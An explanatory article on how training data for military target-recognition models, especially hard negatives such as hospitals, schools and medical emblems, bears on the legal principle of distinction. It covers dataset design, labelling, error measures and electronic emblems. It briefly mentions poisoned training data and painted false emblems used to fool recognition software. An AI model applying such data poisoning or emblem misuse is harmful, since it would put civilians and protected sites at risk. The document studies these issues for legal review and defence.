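# Hard negative data and the principle of distinction in machine target recognition

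## Distinction and how a machine learns to recognise targets

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and classify military targets in photographs, video, radar images or other sensor data. Most modern systems learn from examples. Developers give a model a large set of labelled images and adjust its internal parameters until its output agrees with the labels. Examples that contain the target are called positives, and the rest are negatives. A hard negative is a negative that the model scores, or is likely to score, as a positive, usually because it looks like the target. In military work many hard negatives are civilian objects. Mistakes about them matter legally because the principle of distinction, a basic rule of international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict), permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians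 or civilian objects.

Suppose developers have trained a model to find barracks in overhead images, and it flags a hospital. From above, both can look like long blocks of several storeys in a walled compound, with a guarded gate and a vehicle park. Several faults in the training could have caused the error. The negatives may have been fields, roads and small houses, with no hospitals, so that any large walled compound scored highly. An annotator working from an old map may have labelled a hospital as a barracks. Or most of the barracks pictures may have come from one dry region, so that bare ground around a building raised the score. Engineers call a feature like this bare ground a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the dataset but has no bearing on what the object is.

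The training may also have been sound. An operator may have set the model to flag buildings on weak evidence, or the building may have been a barracks until the army moved out last year. Better training data can add the missing examples of hospitals, correct the label and stop the model from relying on the shortcut, but it cannot reveal a change of use that did not alter the building's roof or walls.

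### The legal minimum

The written rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against the latter. Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for military objectives. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

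The treaty defines a civilian object as any object that fails this test, much as engineers define negatives by exclusion. Neither category has a natural boundary, and no dataset can hold an example of everything in either. The term "protected object" covers any civilian object, including those with special protection, such as hospitals.

Article 57 supports distinction by requiring those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military and is neither civilian nor under special protection. They must also refrain from an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection.

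Stricter rules protect hospitals. Article 12 forbids attacks on medical units at all times, and the treaty defines these broadly to include blood transfusion centres, medical depots and pharmaceutical stores, whether fixed or mobile, military or civilian. An army field hospital made up of tents and military trucks is also a medical unit. Under Article 13, a civilian medical unit loses its protection only if it is used, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, protection ends only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning has been ignored.

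Article 13 also lists circumstances that do not count as harmful acts. Staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, sentries or an escort may guard the building, small arms taken from the wounded may be inside, and soldiers may be there for medical reasons. Visible details such as armed men at the gate and uniforms in the yard could push a hospital's score towards "barracks", but they do not remove its legal protection.

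Article 18 provides for marking medical units with the distinctive emblem, such as the red cross, but Article 12 does not make the emblem a condition of protection. A hospital also keeps its protection if a party fails to notify the enemy of its location. Article 18 requires each party to endeavour to adopt methods and procedures for recognising medical units that display the emblem. A party that fielded a detector without testing it on a marked hospital would have trouble showing that it had made this effort.

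Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a legal explainer on the 2026 Iran war, points out that the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty. It adds that the treaty's core provisions on targeting generally reflect customary international law, which binds all states. There is little argument over the two-part definition of a military objective, and the US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words in its Law of War Manual.

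#### Cases of doubt

Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using a school, house, place of worship or other normally civilian object for military action must presume that it is not. States and military lawyers disagree about whether this presumption binds countries outside the treaty.

The US Department of Defense's original 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption, though it did forbid attacks on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, an article from the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, quotes the Department's reason at the time, which was that a presumption would require more certainty than "the realities of war" allow. The Department reversed its position in July 2023. Caroline Krass, then its General Counsel, wrote in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law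 of War Manual* that the new text describes a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. She also noted that the Manual gives the Department's view and not necessarily that of the whole US government.

Some military lawyers objected. One argued, in the second part of a separate Lieber Institute article on the revision, that the law of armed conflict does not require the presumption and that American forces had followed it only as a practice left over from counterinsurgency. In the first part, the same lawyer noted that targeting almost always involves some doubt, and that the revised Manual does not specify how much certainty a commander needs to overcome the presumption. A human adviser can leave this vague, but whoever configures a recognition model has to set a numerical threshold, which neither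 the treaty nor the Manual provides.

The 2023 wording appears to stand. During the Iran war, The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* quoted the Manual's duty to take feasible precautions to verify a target as the rule in force. The surrounding policy has changed more. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported that the Pentagon had gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm, though a partial restoration was possible. The cuts do not alter the legal duty, but they may remove people who would have caught a bad target. The Department updated the Manual three times between 2015 and 2023, so a reviewer working under American rules should cite the edition in force on the day of the review.

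### From labelled images to a flagged building

The basic design of a recognition system is older than deep learning. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical version for radar images to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. In its three stages, pre-screening discarded regions that obviously held no target, discrimination separated real targets from false alarms caused by natural clutter such as rocks and trees, and classification assigned each remaining target to a type. Learning to reject natural clutter does not teach a system to tell a target from a hospital.

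In a modern detector a trained model does most of this work. In outline, training on barracks goes as follows:

1. Annotators draw a box around each barracks in a set of images and give it the label 1. Patches of image without a barracks get the label 0.
2. The model converts the pixels of a patch into a score *s* between 0 and 1.
3. A formula called the loss measures how far the score is from the label. A common choice is −ln(*s*) for a positive and −ln(1 − *s*) for a negative.
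4. The training program changes the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over the whole dataset many times.

Under this formula, hard negatives change the model more than easy ones. A patch of empty desert that already scores 0.01 has a loss of about 0.01. A hospital that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 2.3, some 230 times as large, so it changes the parameters far more. Ten thousand more pictures of desert might change the model less than a few dozen well-chosen pictures of hospitals. Developers look for such cases by hard-negative mining, in which they run the model over images without targets, collect its false alarms and train on them. If the training set contains no hospitals, nothing in training lowers the scores the model gives them.

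After training, someone chooses a threshold, the score above which the model flags an object. A score of 0.9 means that the patch resembles the positives in the training set more than the negatives, in whatever respects the model has come to use. It does not in itself mean a 90 per cent chance that the building is a barracks. Lowering the threshold makes the model flag more barracks, but also more buildings that are not barracks.

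The usual error measures come from counting a model's correct and incorrect classifications at a given threshold. The figures below are invented and describe a model that examines 10,000 buildings.

| Building | Flagged as barracks | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Hospitals | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Other civilian buildings | 89 | 9,761 | 9,850 |
| All | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

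Recall is the share of real targets that the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged buildings that are targets, here 90 of 189, or about 48 per cent. A supplier could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 1 per cent even though more than half of the flagged buildings were civilian, because barracks are rare among the buildings that the model examines.

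Zhou and colleagues say a good system should balance precision and recall. That is a sensible engineering goal, but it treats all false alarms alike. In the table, the model flags fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary civilian buildings but 20 per cent of hospitals. There are so few hospitals that these errors barely change the overall false alarm rate.

#### Flagging a hospital and failing to recognise one

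People often confuse two errors that call for different data. The first is flagging a hospital as a barracks, which is a false positive for the class "barracks". The second is failing to recognise a hospital when the model also has a class "hospital", which is a false negative that lowers recall for that class.

A detector can leave a hospital alone without recognising it, or recognise it and still flag it as a target. A detector whose only class is "barracks" never recognises a hospital, but it may still leave every hospital alone because their scores stay below the threshold. Some detectors score each class separately, and one of these could give the same building 0.8 for "hospital" and 0.7 for "barracks". With a threshold of 0.6, it would recognise the hospital and also flag it as a target, unless the designers had added a rule that the hospital label takes precedence.

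The counts in the table show that one figure is a poor guide to the other. If the model gives each building a single label, the 40 hospitals it did not flag might all be labelled "hospital" or all be labelled "other building". Recall for hospitals could then be anything from zero to 80 per cent, with the same ten hospitals on the target list.

The two errors also have different consequences. Mistaking a hospital for a barracks can put it on the target list, which directly threatens distinction. A hospital that is neither recognised nor flagged as a target is in less immediate danger, but a planner estimating the harm from a strike on the depot next door may leave out its patients. Developers correct the first error by adding hospitals as negatives for the barracks class, and the second by labelling hospitals as positives for a class of their own. A reported accuracy of 95 per cent in recognising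 hospitals does not show how many of the remaining hospitals the model would flag as targets.

### Why a picture does not settle legal status

An object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, but only its nature is reliably visible. The *Expert Q&A* gives examples of each. Tanks, warships and command posts qualify by nature because they are inherently military. A building on high ground may qualify by location if it offers a useful observation point. An object qualifies by purpose if the enemy intends to use it militarily, such as a civilian building it is hardening and fitting with military communications. An apartment block qualifies by use while it houses troops or stores munitions.

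A detector can judge an object's nature most reliably, because something that looks like a tank usually is one. Location depends on where the fighting is, and purpose depends on the enemy's plans. Use may be visible for only an hour, while trucks unload at the door, or not at all. The second half of the legal test, military advantage, is even harder to judge from an image because it depends on what the attacker is trying to achieve and on the circumstances that day. Two identical bridges can differ in legal status because one of them is on the enemy's supply route.

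A site's status can also change while its appearance stays the same. The Q&A cites the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, which a Tomahawk missile struck on the first day of the 2026 war. The site had been a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps many years before, but it was a civilian school at the time of the strike. The Q&A uses the case to make a legal point and does not attribute the strike to recognition software. Datasets can go out of date in the same way, because a label such as "military compound" may be correct when an analyst assigns it but no longer true when someone relies on it.

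The philosopher Kate Devitt argues in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) that a correct identification can still be lucky or unjustified. In her example, a combatant takes a person for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The person is a civilian, but the organisation also treats fighters, so the evidence was poor. Devitt borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick the idea that knowledge has to "track" the facts: a soldier who knows that a person is a civilian would not have believed it had the person been a fighter. The barracks detector does not meet this standard when a building changes use but looks the same. If the soldiers moved out and a hospital moved in, but the walls, roof and yard stayed the same, the detector's score would not fall, so even its correct answers about such buildings rest partly on luck.

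Better sensors narrow the gap, since repeated images can show troops coming and going, and intercepted communications can reveal a headquarters. But soldiers at a hospital may be patients or guards, as Article 13 recognises, so someone still has to interpret the extra evidence. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, observes that targeting law is open-textured and leaves commanders a wide margin of judgement, while software needs precise parameters. Vestner expects the use of AI to make parts of the law more definite over time. For now, a dataset can record that a building looks like a barracks, or that it was one on the date of the photograph, but nobody can label in advance whether it will be a military objective on the date of a future attack.

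### Autonomous weapons and decision support

The harm a recognition error does depends on what happens after the system flags something as a target. The US Department of Defense, in Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further input from an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites a third definition, which the chair of the UN expert group on such weapons put forward in June 2026. It explicitly includes recognition, as it covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target.

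According to Sari, most writers assume that such a weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile that people have set beforehand, such as enemy vehicles of a certain kind, and does not define its own targets. When a trained model does the matching, the profile is in practice the training examples and the threshold. A commander may approve the words "armoured vehicle", but the positive and negative training examples determine whether the model counts an ambulance with a boxy hull as one.

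Older systems seldom faced this problem. The Phalanx gun, which has defended warships since 1980, fires at incoming missiles and aircraft. These targets are military by nature, and civilians are mostly absent where the gun is used. Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets in more environments, where hard negatives will be far more common.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide, and applies no force itself. Vestner lists several military recognition projects, including Project Maven, an American programme that detects, classifies and tracks objects in full-motion video. A fixed building such as the hospital in the opening example is more likely to enter the targeting process on a list from such a system than through a weapon searching for it in flight. Analysts can then check the flagged building against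 maps, hospital registers and recent reports, but they may fail to do so. Vestner warns of automation bias, operators' tendency to rely too heavily on a system's recommendations, and an analyst with four hundred entries to clear in a shift has little time to question each one.

The distinction matters legally because the rules on weapons apply to autonomous weapons, including the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. It does not always reflect a difference in technology. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the American company Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Operators have nonetheless used it with a human making the final decision to strike. The same trained model, with the same errors about hospitals, could be used either way. The American definitions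 may be changing, because a 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

Lawyers disagree about when someone using an autonomous weapon must complete the verification that Article 57 requires. According to Sari, the Red Cross holds that the operator must complete it before launch. Sari thinks this is impossible when the weapon itself finds the particular object. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the object under the law and identifying the actual target, and he argues that the duty continues until the system has identified that target. If he is right, part of the legal check takes place after the operator's last decision, and its quality depends on what the detector learned from its negative examples.

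## Choosing the classes and labelling protected objects

The classes developers assign to negative examples affect which objects a detector must learn to tell apart and which errors anyone can count afterwards. The simplest design puts every non-target into one class, "background". Another gives protected objects their own classes, such as hospital, school and place of worship. Developers can also create a look-alike class for non-targets that resemble the target. They can use the same pictures of hospitals in any of these designs.

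With a single background class, a hospital, a car park and an empty field all carry the label 0. Labelling takes little work because annotators need only find the barracks, but the results are harder to review. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 buildings, background labels would yield only the overall false positive rate of 1 per cent. Ten of the 50 hospitals are among the 99 false alarms, but a reviewer would have to go back through the pictures to find them. The labels also do not show how many hospitals the training set held.

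With named classes, developers can make both counts. They can draw up a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, in which one cell holds the number of hospitals that the model classified as barracks. However, annotators have to know what each building is, and some of the training goes into distinctions that hardly matter for targeting. Many classifiers divide a total score of 1 among the classes, and the loss is −ln(*s*), where *s* is the score of the correct class. If a hospital gets 0.1 for "hospital", the loss is about 2.3 whether the other 0.9 went to "school" or to "barracks", although only the second error puts the building on a target list. The standard formula gives that error no extra weight, but developers can add it.

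A look-alike class focuses training on the cases where mistakes are most likely. But resemblance depends on the sensor and the model, so this year's detector may not flag a warehouse that last year's did. The class also mixes hospitals with warehouses and boarding schools. Suppose 400 of the civilian buildings in the example are look-alikes, including all 50 hospitals, and the model flags 40 of the 400. The error rate for look-alikes is then 10 per cent, which is a better warning than 1 per cent but only half the rate for hospitals.

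| Design | What a reviewer can count | What a reviewer cannot count |
|---|---|---|
| One background class | False alarms on all non-targets together | Hospitals in the data, or hospitals flagged |
| Named protected classes | Examples and errors for each class, including hospitals called barracks | Errors on types of building that have no class |
| Look-alike class | False alarms on difficult non-targets | How many of those false alarms were hospitals |

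A dataset can include labels for classes that the model does not predict. A developer can train a detector to distinguish barracks from everything else and still tag every picture of a hospital as "hospital", which makes it possible to count how many hospitals the detector flags as barracks. The same picture can also be tagged "look-alike". These tags matter more to a reviewer than the model's list of outputs, and a supplier's statement that the system "only detects barracks" is not a reason to omit them.

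Buildings that nobody has identified also need a code. In a one-class scheme they end up in the background, so the model is wrongly trained to treat an unidentified barracks as a negative. *AgenticCity-Bench* (2026), a collection of city maps and images for testing models, has separate codes for "no building" and "unlabeled building", alongside named functions such as healthcare, education and religion. *Identifying Every Building's Function* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) left unlabelled buildings in Shanghai out of the loss, so the model learned nothing from them.

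### Functional Map of the World

*Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) presented a public dataset of more than a million satellite images from 207 countries and territories. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the satellite company DigitalGlobe built it with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It has 62 named categories, including hospital, educational institution, place of worship and military facility, plus a residual 63rd called "false detection". The model receives an image with a box already drawn and has to name what is inside. Scores therefore measure how well a model names what it is shown, not how many false alarms a detector would raise while searching a whole province.

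The "false detection" class covers any content outside the other 62 categories, so despite its name it is not a look-alike class. Christie and colleagues added it to counter a bias in the dataset. Most of the barns were in Europe, for instance, so a model could guess "barn" from the location. A false-detection box in the same image as a barn has the same location and date but a different label, so the model has to use the pixels to tell them apart.

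Pritt and Chern (2020), in *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning*, gave a more practical reason for the class, which is that the detection stage of a working system may pass on many false detections. The two Lockheed Martin engineers had 11,000 such images for their entry in the dataset's public contest, where they stood second at the time of writing. Training on these images as a separate class worked better than calling an image a false detection whenever its highest score fell below a cut-off such as 0.5. A model may not give low scores to kinds of building it has never seen, so its training data should include examples of them.

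Christie and colleagues tested five baseline models. The table gives F1 scores for three of them in the four categories that matter most here. The model in the last column, which used image sequences and metadata such as location, time and camera angle, did best on average.

| Category | Metadata only | Images only | Images and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.012 | 0.404 | 0.458 |
| Educational institution | 0.157 | 0.475 | 0.557 |
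| Place of worship | 0.362 | 0.658 | 0.735 |
| Military facility | 0.426 | 0.564 | 0.655 |

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* for one class into a single number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both *P* and *R* are high. A model with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas their plain average is 0.55.

The hospital F1 score of 0.458 is consistent with several combinations of precision and recall. Both could be 0.458. If precision was 0.90 and recall 0.31, the model seldom misapplied the label "hospital" but missed more than two thirds of the hospitals. If precision was 0.31 and recall 0.90, it found nine in ten hospitals, but most of what it labelled a hospital was something else. Even precision and recall together would not show which of the 62 other labels the model gave the hospitals it missed. F1 would be the same whether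 it labelled them all office buildings or all military facilities. Hospital F1 also falls when the model labels a barracks a hospital, which deprives an attacker of a target but puts no patients at risk.

The evidence suggests that classifiers tend to confuse classes that resemble each other. Pritt and Chern's system labelled 56 per cent of shipyards as ports. It recognised only 37 per cent of police stations, and labelled 10 per cent as places of worship, 10 per cent as fire stations and 7 per cent as office buildings. *DOFA-CLIP* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a newer model on eight datasets that it had not trained on, with most mistakes falling between classes that people also confuse or whose meanings overlap. Most of the missed hospitals were therefore probably labelled as schools, offices or blocks of flats. But Pritt and Chern's discussion doesn't say how many hospitals were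 labelled as military facilities, and a reviewer concerned with distinction should ask for that cell of the confusion matrix.

### Scores since 2025

The 2017 figures are out of date because models have improved. Per-class results also vary more now, because researchers use different classes, inputs and kinds of score. *NARA* (2026), which has no hospital class, classifies buildings from their outlines and surroundings on a map, without images. Its F1 was 0.90 for educational buildings and 0.97 for residential ones. For civic and community institutions it was only 0.52, though that was still twice the score of the earlier model it was compared with.

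In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) tested seven pretrained models on infrastructure classes that again left out hospitals and schools. The best model averaged 0.58 over ten classes. Scores reached 0.85 for airports but fell between 0.28 and 0.46 for many of the power-sector classes. The pixels were 10 metres across, compared with about half a metre in the 2017 images, so the low scores for substations are weak evidence of what a military sensor could achieve. *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* (2025) reports that LHRS-Bot, a model that answers questions about satellite images, scored below 57 per cent accuracy on Functional Map of the World.

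*BuildFunc-MoE* (2025) reports the highest recent figure, which is also the one that needs the most care. The model sorts buildings in the Chinese city of Wuhan into nine functions, including medical and educational. Its average score was 87.6 per cent, measured as the overlap between predicted and true areas divided by their combined area. But the model also received the names and categories of places from Baidu Maps, and the true labels came largely from site boundaries in the same service. An entry such as "Outpatient Building" nearly reveals the label. The result shows that a good map helps to find hospitals, but not that a model could recognise them from the air in a city where the map is poor.

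Class design also affects reported accuracy. *BuildingSense* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose models from 2025 on photographs and descriptions of buildings in New York. The best accuracy was 0.55 when the models chose among 14 broad classes, and it was lower with 26 narrow ones. A supplier can therefore raise a score by merging classes. *GBA-UBF* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of nearly four million buildings in southern China, puts healthcare, transport and government agencies into one class called "Public Services". This may suit a town planner, but a hospital and a ministry have the same label, so nobody could use it to measure errors on hospitals. In a targeting dataset, separate classes are more useful even if they lower the score.

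### Uneven coverage

Functional Map of the World covers most countries, but very unevenly. It has 18,750 image sequences from the United States, 540 from Iran, 35 from Afghanistan and 19 from Palestine. Afghanistan and Palestine each have fewer sequences than the dataset has categories. Some war zones are better covered, with 1,224 sequences from Syria and 1,129 from Iraq. These totals cover all categories, so a developer who wanted to know how many Iranian hospitals the model was trained on would have to count them separately.

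The imbalance matters because the same kind of building looks different in different places. Guthrie and colleagues dropped waterworks from their results because designs varied so much between regions that the class had no consistent appearance in their images. Hospitals may vary as much. A model that has learned from American examples to associate hospitals with large car parks, helipads and several linked wings will have little evidence that a two-storey clinic behind a wall in Kandahar is a hospital. If its barracks examples include walled compounds from that region but its hospital examples do not, it will probably classify the clinic as a barracks.

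Developers can correct this by collecting images of hospitals, schools and mosques from the places where the system will operate, but the images of barracks must come from there too. They also need to avoid splitting neighbouring sites between the training and test data, because a model can then do well by recognising the neighbourhood. Guthrie and colleagues divided the globe into blocks 200 kilometres wide and assigned each block entirely to training, validation or testing. As a result, 46.5 per cent of the images were in a different set than under a random split.

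### Shortcuts in the metadata

Christie and colleagues trained one of the five baselines from 2017 on metadata alone, partly to measure bias in the dataset. The model received the map zone, the date and time, the angles of the sun and camera, the pixel size and the dimensions of the box, but no image. It scored only 0.012 on hospitals. On military facilities it scored 0.426, about two thirds of the score of the best model that used images.

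Part of that 0.426 came from real, if weak, evidence, because military bases are large and the size of the box reflects this. The map zone, however, becomes a shortcut if collectors found most of their military facilities in certain zones. A model with such data has non-visual cues for "military facility" and almost none for "hospital", which should worry a reviewer. In a zone full of labelled bases, the model would tend to misclassify an ambiguous hospital compound as a military facility. This is an inference from the scores, and Christie and colleagues did not test it.

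They checked whether metadata helped only by exploiting bias. When they scored images individually, adding metadata raised the average F1 of their sequence model from 0.684 to 0.735. They then removed every test case that the metadata-only model had answered correctly. On the rest, adding metadata raised F1 only from 0.693 to 0.702. This suggests that metadata helped mostly in cases that could be answered from metadata alone. The test is harsh, though, because the remaining cases include all those in which the metadata pointed to the wrong answer.

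Metadata can also carry traces of the annotation process. Pritt and Chern gave their system the number of boxes in each image, though they admitted they saw no reason why it should matter, and relied on training to determine whether it was useful. But that number depends more on the annotators' instructions than on the building. Missing data can also reflect how a dataset was made. In BuildingSense, street photographs are often missing for infrastructure and public-service buildings, partly because camera cars cannot enter secured sites, so a model could learn to treat a missing photograph as a sign of a secure facility.

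A reviewer can ask for a model trained only on the targeting dataset's metadata, which takes little effort to produce. If it picks out barracks well, something other than appearance separates the positives from the negatives. Developers can then drop the metadata fields responsible, or take hospitals and barracks from the same images, as Christie and colleagues did with their false-detection boxes. Dropping the fields is not always enough, because soil colour, haze and shadow length in the images can also reveal the region or season.

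### Where labels come from

Few annotators can tell what a building is used for from an image of its roof. Most datasets therefore start from a map, often OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain. Christie and colleagues found its labels inconsistent, wrong or missing for a large share of the world's buildings. Guthrie and colleagues compared 376 power sites in Maine and New Hampshire with official records and found that the most common error was confusion between two types of substation, while missing sites were rarer. In Shanghai, however, Li and colleagues estimated that the map recorded site functions for about 30 per cent of the urban area. A building without a hospital tag may therefore still be a hospital that no volunteer has labelled.

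For Functional Map of the World, crowd workers then checked the locations taken from maps. They looked at a circled spot on an image and pressed one key if the object was there, another if it was not and a third if cloud hid it. A smaller, trusted group drew the boxes, and a second trusted group graded them. In all, 642 people spent about 2,800 hours on the work. The crowd's check can fail, as it did for wind farms. Maps yielded 1,938 usable locations in the United States, but the crowd rejected many, probably because thin towers are hard to see from directly above.

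The same filter could remove the most useful hospitals. If workers confirm a hospital only when it looks like one, the dataset loses the hospitals that look like barracks, which are the hard negatives. Labels in the Wuhan dataset were also checked against images, with "multi-wing structures" treated as a sign of a hospital. No source measures how many atypical hospitals such checks discard, but a reviewer can ask for the rejected locations and inspect them.

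Software can introduce a similar error on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues first labelled each building by the businesses and services listed in or near it, giving more weight to closer ones. If more than half of the building's nearest neighbours shared a label, the building then took that label. This works well for houses, which stand among other houses, but it would label a clinic or a small barracks surrounded by blocks of flats as residential. Protected objects often differ from the buildings around them, so this kind of smoothing can replace their correct labels with wrong ones.

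Official records are usually better. The BuildingSense labels came from the New York city government, and annotators changed them only when they were clearly wrong. Military developers can also ask intelligence analysts, who may know from other sources what goes on inside a building. Another source is no-strike lists, the armed forces' registers of sites they should not attack. Developers can match the coordinates on such a list with images to quickly find hospitals and schools in the region where the system will operate. But the list contains only sites that somebody has reported and entered, so developers cannot use it to label other buildings as unprotected.

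### Labels and time

Buildings change use, which Christie and colleagues gave as one reason why a building's function is hard to identify by eye. Their image sequences span 3.8 years on average, while OpenStreetMap may record only a site's current use. Chen and colleagues estimate, from earlier research, that outdated listings and changes of brand make about 8 per cent of such labels wrong. Most of those changes are probably shops replacing other shops. The rate for hospitals and barracks could be much lower, but it could be much higher in a war, when clinics move into whatever buildings are still standing and armies requisition schools.

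An old label does less harm in a training set than on a target list, provided that its date matches the image. A 2015 photograph of a building that was then a barracks is a correct positive, even if the building became a school in 2020. But if a developer attaches the old label to a new photograph, the model learns from a school labelled as a barracks. Each record therefore needs the date of the image and the period for which the label holds, so that a developer can find mismatches automatically. Correcting the training set would not stop a planner from relying on the 2015 label for a strike today, which is the danger that the school in Minab showed.

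### Sites with more than one use

Many datasets allow only one label per building. Chen and colleagues labelled each building by its dominant function and left out a mixed-use class, although they cite research that more than 35 per cent of buildings in dense cities such as London and New York have several functions. Under their rule, the label for an office tower would not record a clinic on its ground floor. The Wuhan dataset has a mixed-use class, but the label does not show whether the mixture includes a clinic. Where mapped sites overlapped, its builders usefully gave priority to specialised ones such as hospitals and universities.

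In targeting, "dual-use" usually means that both civilians and armed forces rely on an object, such as a power station that supplies a city and an air base. Additional Protocol I has no such category. An object is a military objective if it meets the two-part test at the time, and otherwise it is civilian. Labelling power stations as positives in a dataset because an army might use them means treating every power station as a military objective before anyone has applied the test.

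The label should instead record what annotators can know: the site's physical type and every known function, with dated evidence for each function. An invented entry might read "three-storey block in walled compound; built as barracks; hospital since 2021; source, health ministry register, March 2026; no emblem visible". The entry omits whether the site is a military objective, because that depends on the circumstances on the day of the attack. When a military function is uncertain or temporary, developers can exclude the site from the "barracks" loss, as Li and colleagues did with unlabelled buildings, and still use it to train the "hospital" class.

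Military hospitals are also protected, and they need particular care because many stand inside bases. If an annotator draws one large box around the base and labels it "military facility", the hospital becomes part of a positive example. Christie and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in Japan, where annotators could not easily tell which buildings belonged to a school. Annotators of a targeting dataset need to draw a separate box around the hospital before training, because the label on the larger box cannot be divided afterwards.

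### The red cross, red crescent and red crystal

The protective emblems look like an easier problem because they exist to be recognised. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in April 2026, argues that the US Department of Defense should require targeting systems to recognise them. The department does not specifically require such systems to recognise humanitarian workers. Aid convoys are also natural hard negatives because they travel in columns, sometimes in armoured vehicles. Aid agencies store supplies in guarded compounds, and their staff use radios heavily and talk to armed groups to arrange safe passage. The article proposes pass/fail tests that a system fails if it recommends a strike when an emblem is present. It also calls for the International Committee of the Red Cross to set up a working group on training data and standards.

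The article goes further and says that emblems "appear to be absent" from military training sets, or that the models treat them as background noise. This is an inference from a general description of battlefield data as mostly combat and lawful targets at the front, and the article does not cite an inspection of any training set. The claim may well be right, but outsiders can rarely check it. A reviewer with access to a system's training set can settle the question for that system by counting the images that contain an emblem.

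The case for including emblems holds however common the gap is. Article 18 already calls for parties to endeavour to recognise marked medical units, and pictures of the emblem are easy to collect or simulate. Some armies also use the same vehicle for fighting and for carrying the wounded. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) lists the Boxer, the Fuchs and the M113 among others. It also shows two nearly identical British tracked vehicles, one for engineers and one for medics, whose main visible difference is their small emblems. Pairs like this make good training examples because the model has to learn the emblem to tell them apart.

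The emblem is often too small to see. In satellite images with half-metre pixels, a one-metre red cross on the roof of an ambulance is only two pixels wide. Buildings carry larger emblems, but many models shrink each image to 224 pixels across. If the image shows a compound 500 metres wide, each pixel then covers more than two metres, and a five-metre cross on a roof is about two pixels wide. Developers can avoid this loss of detail by running a separate emblem detector on the full-size image. But no training set can help a model recognise an emblem that the camera did not capture. Hinck and colleagues list low resolution, weather and partial obstruction among the causes. They add that the painted emblem shows only in visible light, so it gives no protection against a weapon that relies on infrared or radar.

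Their remedy is a "cross-frequency" emblem that other sensors could detect. The German defence ministry funded the work. An earlier version, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues' *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), sets out how it might work for a hospital:

1. The hospital sends out a radar signal, and the approaching weapon picks it up.
2. The weapon uses the signal and its own GPS position to work out where the hospital is.
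3. It asks a database whether a protected site is registered at that position.
4. It sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital and waits for the reply.
5. If the reply comes, it breaks off the attack and leaves the area.

The scheme would work without image recognition, but it would need transmitters at hospitals, extra sensors on weapons and a database that weapons could reach during a war, when an enemy may be jamming both radio and GPS. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could decide what to do when a signal is missing. For people and vehicles on the move, they propose putting electronic tags on all portable weapons instead, and protecting anyone without a tag. They accept that every manufacturer would have to take part. Fighters would also have an obvious reason to remove their tags. A Just Security article welcomes the Red Cross's interest in new emblems but argues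 that existing proposals are too technically demanding for wide adoption, and favours starting with the emblems already in use.

A more basic objection is that protective emblems can be misused. An army that knows its enemy's software will not strike a red cross could paint one on an ammunition truck. Better images cannot solve this, because a false emblem may look identical to a genuine one. Hinck and colleagues discuss encryption and authentication for the electronic emblem, but these would not help with the painted one. Just Security also mentions poisoned training data, meaning images that someone has planted or altered to make a model err. It answers that the law forbids misuse of the emblem, and that one side's crime does not release the other from its duty to protect civilians. In a decision-support system, misuse has a modest practical effect, because a detected emblem can send the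 case to an analyst, and a false one then only delays the attack. An autonomous weapon out of contact with its operator has to attack or break off, so misuse would benefit the enemy more.

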